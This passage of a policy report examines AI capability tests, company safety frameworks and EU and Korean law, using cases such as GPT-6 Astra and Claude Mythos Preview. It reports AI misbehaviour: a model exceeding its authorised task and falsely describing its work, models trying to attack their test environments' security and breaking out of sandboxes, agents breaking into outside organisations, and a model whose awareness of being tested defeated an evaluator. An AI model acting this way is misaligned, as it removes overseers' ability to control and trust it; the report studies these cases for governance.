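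The trial doesn't measure the worst-case risk either, as Hong and colleagues caution. A determined attacker might be better at using AI than students with four hours of training in it, or might have software that connects the model to laboratory equipment. But an attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied in the trial.

Such a trial is also slow. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. The sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. The trial used models from the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 generations, with GPT-5 added partway through. By the time the results appeared, METR had already measured a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. A regulator could speed up the analysis, but the eight weeks in the laboratory alone would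 take up most of Marlow's eleven-week delay. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would also cost several times as much.

Tests of AI's ability to do research raise a similar problem. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warns at the end of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models kept improving rapidly on tasks where a computer could check the answer but did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

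Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the tests do. He relies little on data from Anthropic, which he says has released less. If he is right, a trigger based on test horizons would take effect too early for a danger that depends on months of independent research. The gap between test results and real work is probably smaller for Marlow's test, because a computer can usually check whether an attack on a network worked.

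### The STREAM reporting standard

An outsider can't judge whether a test measures the right danger without knowing what the test contained and how the company ran it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations, and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A good report gives the number of questions, an example question, the scoring method, the exact model version, the effort put into elicitation, the uncertainty of the result and how people did on the same test. A reader can grade each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

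The criterion most relevant to a trigger is which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the company chose those ranges before running the test. In an illustration by McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Since the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so further testing is needed.

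A company that fails an easy test should face further tests before facing a long delay. A test as hard as the real task is better at establishing a danger than at ruling it out. Marlow's is such a test if its practice networks are as well defended as real ones.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, but none of the reports met the other seven. No report included an example test question, gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would show the company's conclusion to be wrong.

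Details missing from a company's report can change how a reader understands a score. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI's report gave o3 a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. When the test's designers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A rule requiring new safeguards whenever a model clearly outperformed its predecessor would have applied to o3 under the designers' version of the test but not under OpenAI's.

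Companies may have good reason not to publish everything, since a detailed question about a pathogen could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the report that it had received them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, recommends publishing one example question with any hazardous parts removed.

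STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could describe a useless test in full detail and satisfy every criterion, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM's first version also doesn't cover red-teaming or trials like Hong and colleagues'. A law could still use it as a minimum standard for reporting. If Marlow has to report how many attempts its testers made at each network, it will be harder for the company to stay below the limit by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

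### Deeper access for testers

Even with a complete report, outsiders depend on the testing the company did. They can learn more by testing the model themselves, but how much depends on their access. METR (2026) had online access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks for its review, published in September 2026. It said the work wasn't meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

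METR had much more access in a separate investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

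That difference could decide whether a rule applies. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi. But better access didn't produce a precise figure. If a law drew the line at a doubling, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 wouldn't show whether a company had crossed it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

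Some questions can't be answered without access to a company's internal systems. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves less, it may be more trustworthy or just better at avoiding detection. METR says that testing a finished model before release can't settle this, and that outsiders would need internal access. A law could give auditors a right to this access, which companies now grant voluntarily.

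### Repeating tests after release

Hong and colleagues argue that policy on biological risk should rest on continuous testing, because models and their users change. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggest a lighter assessment every three months. A trial in a real laboratory can't run that often. But a regulator could hold one every year or two to find out how well the cheaper written tests predict what people can do, and adjust the limit accordingly.

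Repeating the test catches some dangerous models that the first round missed. In the invented example, 83 of the 100 models pass, including 2 dangerous ones. If the errors in a second round are independent of those in the first, it catches 1.6 of those 2 on average. It also wrongly flags about 8 of the 81 safe models that passed, which customers may already depend on by then. If the same flaw affects both rounds, as it did with Volkswagen, the same dangerous models will pass again.

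Repeated tests come too late once Marlow has published a model's weights, so the test before release has to be good enough by itself.

### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

A rule can also put the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does, and require precautions until the evidence rules out the danger. Some AI companies have already made decisions on this basis. Such a rule with a 24-hour trigger would have required safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the interval from METR's usual scoring extends to 40 hours. A rule triggered by a doubling would also have required safeguards after the biology trial, because the results did not rule out a factor of 2.62.

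Under this rule, a company that wants to avoid the precautions has to produce better evidence, whereas under an ordinary trigger a vague or badly designed test does it no harm. The company would still have a reason to put little effort into drawing out the model's full capabilities, since a low score with a narrow margin of error would exempt it from the precautions.

The drawback is that poor tests can rule out very little. If every frontier model falls into the uncertain range, the test can't distinguish between them, and every company faces the same obligations. That is tolerable if the precautions are cheap, but very expensive if they include an eleven-week delay.

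A rule with two limits can reduce the cost. Using the earlier table of limits, suppose that a score above 20 networks leads to a delay, while a score above 5 and up to 20 requires only that the company check its customers' identities and watch for misuse. The delay then applies to 7 models, 2 of them safe. The lighter precautions apply to 29 models, 25 of them safe. The other 64 models, including 1 dangerous one, face neither requirement. If the lighter precautions cost $20 million per model, the total cost to companies with safe models is $1.5 billion, compared with $4.5 billion under the single limit of ten. However, 4 dangerous models go on sale with only the lighter precautions, so the two-limit rule is better only if those precautions stop most attackers.

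Such a rule also needs to cover cases where testers cannot give a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model behaved as intended. The model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results. An ordinary trigger would let the company release the model without a result, whereas a rule that requires the danger to be ruled out would keep the precautions in place.

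Precautions shouldn't stay in place forever, and a company needs to know what evidence would lift them. If the regulator never specifies that evidence, no test can end the precautions, and they become permanent.

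## What AI companies did when their own tests crossed a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have imposed precautions on models after their own tests, often because they couldn't rule out a danger. Both publish safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare what each company said it would do with what it later reported doing. But almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### How the frameworks link a result to an action

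OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three risks: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model rated "High" makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and one rated "Critical" could create a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

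If Marlow used OpenAI's framework, it would run its network test on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give that version the best tools available. It would compare the score of fourteen with an "indicative threshold" chosen beforehand, then send the score to an internal committee, which OpenAI calls the Safety Advisory Group. The committee could conclude that the model had High capability or ask for more evidence, such as an assessment by outside experts.

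A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. The committee judges whether they do, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject its advice. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

A score above ten would therefore start a discussion inside Marlow without settling it. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

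Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
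- It can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed the thresholds in its policy. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It thinks all companies should make a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, but it doesn't promise to do so itself if its rivals don't.

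OpenAI's indicative thresholds are closer to Marlow's limit of ten, but neither company has a trigger that requires it to act on a score alone.

### Safeguards added without proof of danger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the model had passed one and Anthropic had added a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Uncertainty therefore counted against the company, as it does in drug law.

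Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards and still put the model on sale. The safeguards include filters on requests and answers, checks on trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost as reasonable.

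On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was free to relax the standard days before having to meet it.

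OpenAI took a similar step in biology. In June 2025 it announced precautions as its models approached the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It released both with added safeguards.

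The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues didn't settle whether the biological precautions were necessary. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high.

The threshold for automating AI research became ambiguous too. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Writing a report is far less burdensome than postponing a release, so this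 case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the precaution were more burdensome.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more with the decision that Lyons cites. In April 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic lost the potential revenue from a general release, though it may also have gained a reputation for caution.

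None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattacks, and the policy's list of changes doesn't show that any such threshold has been removed since the February 2026 rewrite. The restriction seems to have rested on the company's judgement alone. On 2 April, Anthropic had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause work even when the policy didn't require it.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale even though the model had crossed no published cyber threshold. A company can evidently take an expensive precaution without a trigger. Because no trigger was involved, the case is weak evidence that triggers work, and it gives no assurance that the next model will be handled the same way.

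### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has a cyber threshold, and GPT-6 Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

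On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever it could act by itself.

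The final assessment followed on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

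OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release and began selling Astra in early September. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but wider access for defenders was to follow. Marlow similarly reserved its unfiltered version for security firms.

OpenAI may not have followed its own rule. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only part of the work on Astra. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began with the Critical rating, and that the safeguards were ready by 1 September. But it worked out the Critical standard when it already had a model that might be Critical, and then decided for itself that the model met the standard. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August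 2026, it was still planning the update.

*Path to Astra* describes two dangers that the safeguards must cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model itself, but gives no pass mark for either. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but without a pass mark nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that was enough. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has filters and account monitoring behind the model's refusals, so the true risk could be much lower.

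To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests, since zero attempts in 30 would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 10%. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two tests measured different situations, so both results may be right, but a regulator relying only on OpenAI's test would have been much more reassured about Astra.

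The precautions required more computing and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI attributed the two-week pause both to Astra's possible Critical rating and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The 7 August decision to pause some work on Astra is better evidence of the effect of a test, because OpenAI tied it directly to the results. OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released Astra, so nobody outside the company can calculate the cost of the delay.

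### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

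Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, Jain also said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may be more inclined to carry on without permission.

This was the strongest company action of the six, since OpenAI withheld a whole product that was weeks from release. But the bar Jain mentioned isn't one of the published High or Critical thresholds, which concern what a model can do. The 2025 framework requires some protection against misbehaving models but doesn't limit how often a model may exceed its authority or misreport its work.

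OpenAI has since described its procedure in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Under this procedure, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. These reviews are closer to the checkpoints in *Certified Safe*, although OpenAI carries them out itself.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want a programming assistant that falsely reports finishing its work. The decision is therefore better evidence that companies act on faults their customers would notice than that they act on dangers to people who don't use the product.

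### Uncertainty, restriction and refusal

| Model | What the company concluded | What it did | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out serious help with chemical or biological weapons | Added filters and security | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Could not rule out High in biology | Added safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out High in cybersecurity | Added safeguards | Yes |
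| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could find and exploit flaws in widely used software | Restricted access | Selected users only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Paused some work and added safeguards | Yes, with restricted cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Withheld the model | No |

Astra is the only one of the six that a company declared to be over a published threshold, and OpenAI had begun to act 25 days earlier, when it was still unsure whether Astra had crossed it. In the first three cases, the companies acted only because they were uncertain. A rule that applied only after a clear crossing would have required nothing of the companies for Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.3-Codex.

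The frameworks mostly led companies to add safeguards or narrow access. The two models that companies kept from the general public, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, had not crossed any published threshold that called for withholding them. A law that copied the published thresholds would therefore leave out the judgements behind these two decisions, which were the largest sacrifices the companies made.

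These decisions show that AI companies will sometimes give up revenue because of a test result. They can't show how often, because a company that saw a worrying result and released the model anyway would have little reason to announce it. They also come from only two companies, both of which have presented themselves as careful.

These cases also do not show how a company would behave under a duty it opposed. In each case the company chose the precaution, its timing and the evidence that would end it, whereas the federal government imposed the 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5. Marlow might accept an eleven-week delay chosen by its own managers, but look for a way to score nine if a regulator imposed the same delay over its objections.

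### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is the best evidence of what a company does when it expects a promise to become very burdensome. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that a danger was real, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the policy's requirements for more powerful models. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards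 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Its deeper argument is that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. To see when this argument holds, suppose that Marlow and a rival are both about to release models that can attack networks, and that a major attack would cost $100 billion.

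| Who delays | Chance of a major attack | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | None | None |
| Marlow alone | 1.8% | $200 million | $500 million |
| Both | 0.5% | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

If Marlow delays alone, most attackers use the rival's model, and the delay's drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. If both companies delay, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but each can correctly conclude that delaying alone isn't worthwhile, so neither does. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, and the public has good reason not to rely on voluntary pledges.

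Anthropic has replaced its old promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, when the pressure to skimp on safety would be greatest. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

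"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger either promise. Anthropic has also changed its definition of the AI research threshold. Since July 2026, a model does not cross it if AI makes research dramatically faster but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and conceded that the threshold had been difficult to define.

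METR's Ajeya Cotra says Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold. Even if Anthropic agreed, the policy wouldn't necessarily require a delay. The company would first have to find that it had a clear lead, or that its competitors' safeguards were better than its own.

GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomed the regular risk reports that the new version requires, but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

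That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but the critics' main point about pledges still holds. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, but it acknowledged that this had not yet happened when it changed the rule.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the rival's release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

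### Who could have stopped a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety official have the final say on whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

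Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request an external review of a risk report. Otherwise, a review is required only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements. But they can't stop a release, and they have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, by which time the model may already be on sale.

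At least 200 employees also see each report in full, and staff can report violations anonymously. That makes a bad result harder to hide, because many people would have to stay silent.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but the company's leaders can overrule it, subject to oversight by a board committee. In its November account, OpenAI says that the group "may" review decisions at each stage, which makes its role less certain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

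Outsiders have had few chances to check whether the companies follow their frameworks. METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, wasn't meant to check this. Anthropic now commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic has published one list of its own failures, in October 2024. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, and left out some basic elicitation techniques. It had also failed to design one set of tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

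Anthropic deserves credit for listing these lapses, since few outsiders could have discovered them. But the company responded partly by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet calculate one reliably. Both changes may have been sensible, and a regulator might have made them too, but it would have had to consider whether a company that missed a deadline should get a longer one.

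Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish it until the day it takes effect. Anthropic needed no outside permission to drop its pledge in February. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

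## What follows from test results under laws in force

No country has a rule quite like Marlow's, which required a test, set the limit at ten networks before anyone knew the score, and let a regulator fine the company and order it to withdraw the model. Governments have written many provisions on AI testing, but hardly any specify what a developer must do after a bad result.

### Few laws make a developer test its model

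*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for rules on general-purpose AI. The sample includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil, but not the United States or China, because the survey covers places that have to govern frontier models built elsewhere.

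Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators from 8 June to 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. They counted a provision as a rule on evaluation only if it required an identified party to measure or check something and specified what. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

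The search produced 136 provisions on evaluation from sixteen jurisdictions. Only six are binding, which Schwab and colleagues define as "hard law in force", as opposed to guidance and codes, strategies, and unpassed bills. Four of the six require an evaluation. Of these four, one has the European Commission check certain AI systems before they reach the market, and another requires audits of the AI that Brazilian courts use. Only Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act apply to the company that built the model.

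Making the other 130 provisions binding would not turn them into triggers. Provisions that call for safety testing are the most common kind, and the great majority of them give no threshold, benchmark or failing result. Of the 136 provisions, 90 let the party concerned assess itself, and only 30 provide for an independent outside assessor.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't require changes to them. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make evaluation compulsory, but none had passed by the end of July.

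Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a document, so a long guidance paper can add more provisions to the counts than a strict law. They coded what texts require, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which makes the line between binding and non-binding provisions less sharp than it appears in the counts. They also built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU could be expected to fill them best.

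### What the AI Act requires after a bad result

The AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) then requires the developer to evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model against theft and attack.

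Under Article 55, Marlow would have to run something like its network test, and it couldn't simply ignore the fourteen. But the article sets no score at which the duty to act begins and no limit on how much risk may remain afterwards.

A Code of Practice fills part of this gap. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Under its fourth commitment, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify in advance which systemic risks they will accept, and decide on that basis whether to continue with development, release or use. Under the detailed measures, their criteria should include capability levels that testers can measure. Marlow could write its limit of ten networks into these criteria and would then have a trigger, though Marlow would have set it itself.

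Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Schwab and colleagues point out that only an official European standard does, and nobody has yet published one for general-purpose models. If Marlow signed the Code and then ignored the limit it had set for itself, it would lose its easiest proof of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show that Marlow had broken the Act.

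The European Commission can compel a company to comply under Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself when the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may request access to the model, including the source code.

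If such an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may request that the company reduce the risk. It may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The same maximum applies to a company that breaks the Act's rules, refuses access to a model, or withholds or falsifies information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show intent or negligence and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

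With a turnover of €20 billion, Marlow could be fined up to €600 million, far more than under the American state laws. However, the Commission has discretion over whether to use each of these powers. It can recall a model without testing it, and it can take no action after testing a model and finding it dangerous. The Act therefore allows the Commission to impose Marlow's delay but does not require it to do so at any test score.

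### Enforcement in Europe so far

Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, it described technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and said it might use its formal powers where talks weren't enough.

The AI Office was also short of staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff and opening confidential channels for whistleblowers and complaints. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at about 125 people, who also handle copyright, labelling and other matters.

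The AI Office took its first formal step in late August, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Other requests did not concern dangerous capabilities. According to Mondaq, more than 30 went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined the informal talks.

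The Commission sharpened its tone after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also setting up secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

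In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. As of mid-October, the public record contained such requests but no fine, restriction or recall.

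That record is short, and ten weeks would be quick for any regulator to reach a decision. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed break-ins rather than test results, so the record is little evidence of whether the Commission would act on a bad test result.

The incidents did expose a difficulty with tests before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU's market. The Act's text offers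 some support to each side, because Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development.

If the narrower reading is right, the Commission has the least power over Marlow in January, when the test result arrives. Marlow needs no permission to release the model in March, and the Commission's clearest powers begin once it is on sale. Withdrawing the model in April would come too late if Marlow had already published the weights.

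Regulators may also struggle to get access to the models they want to test. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. A regulator can't act on a test it can't run, and fining a company for refusing access may do little if the company's own government forbids it to grant access.

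### South Korea

South Korea's Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 30, the provision that the survey counts, companies must endeavour to have "high-impact" AI checked and certified before they offer it. High-impact AI means AI for uses such as health care and energy, so the article has little to do with a frontier model's general capabilities. It is also hard to prove that a company failed to endeavour. Schwab and colleagues seem inconsistent about the article. In their findings, they count it as a binding duty that reaches the developer, but in their abstract they say that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

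Another part of the Act is closer to Marlow's case. Under Article 32 and its implementing decree, a company whose AI system took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and send the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues classify this as risk assessment, which they count separately from evaluation. They note that the Act doesn't name any catastrophic danger, such as help with biological weapons.

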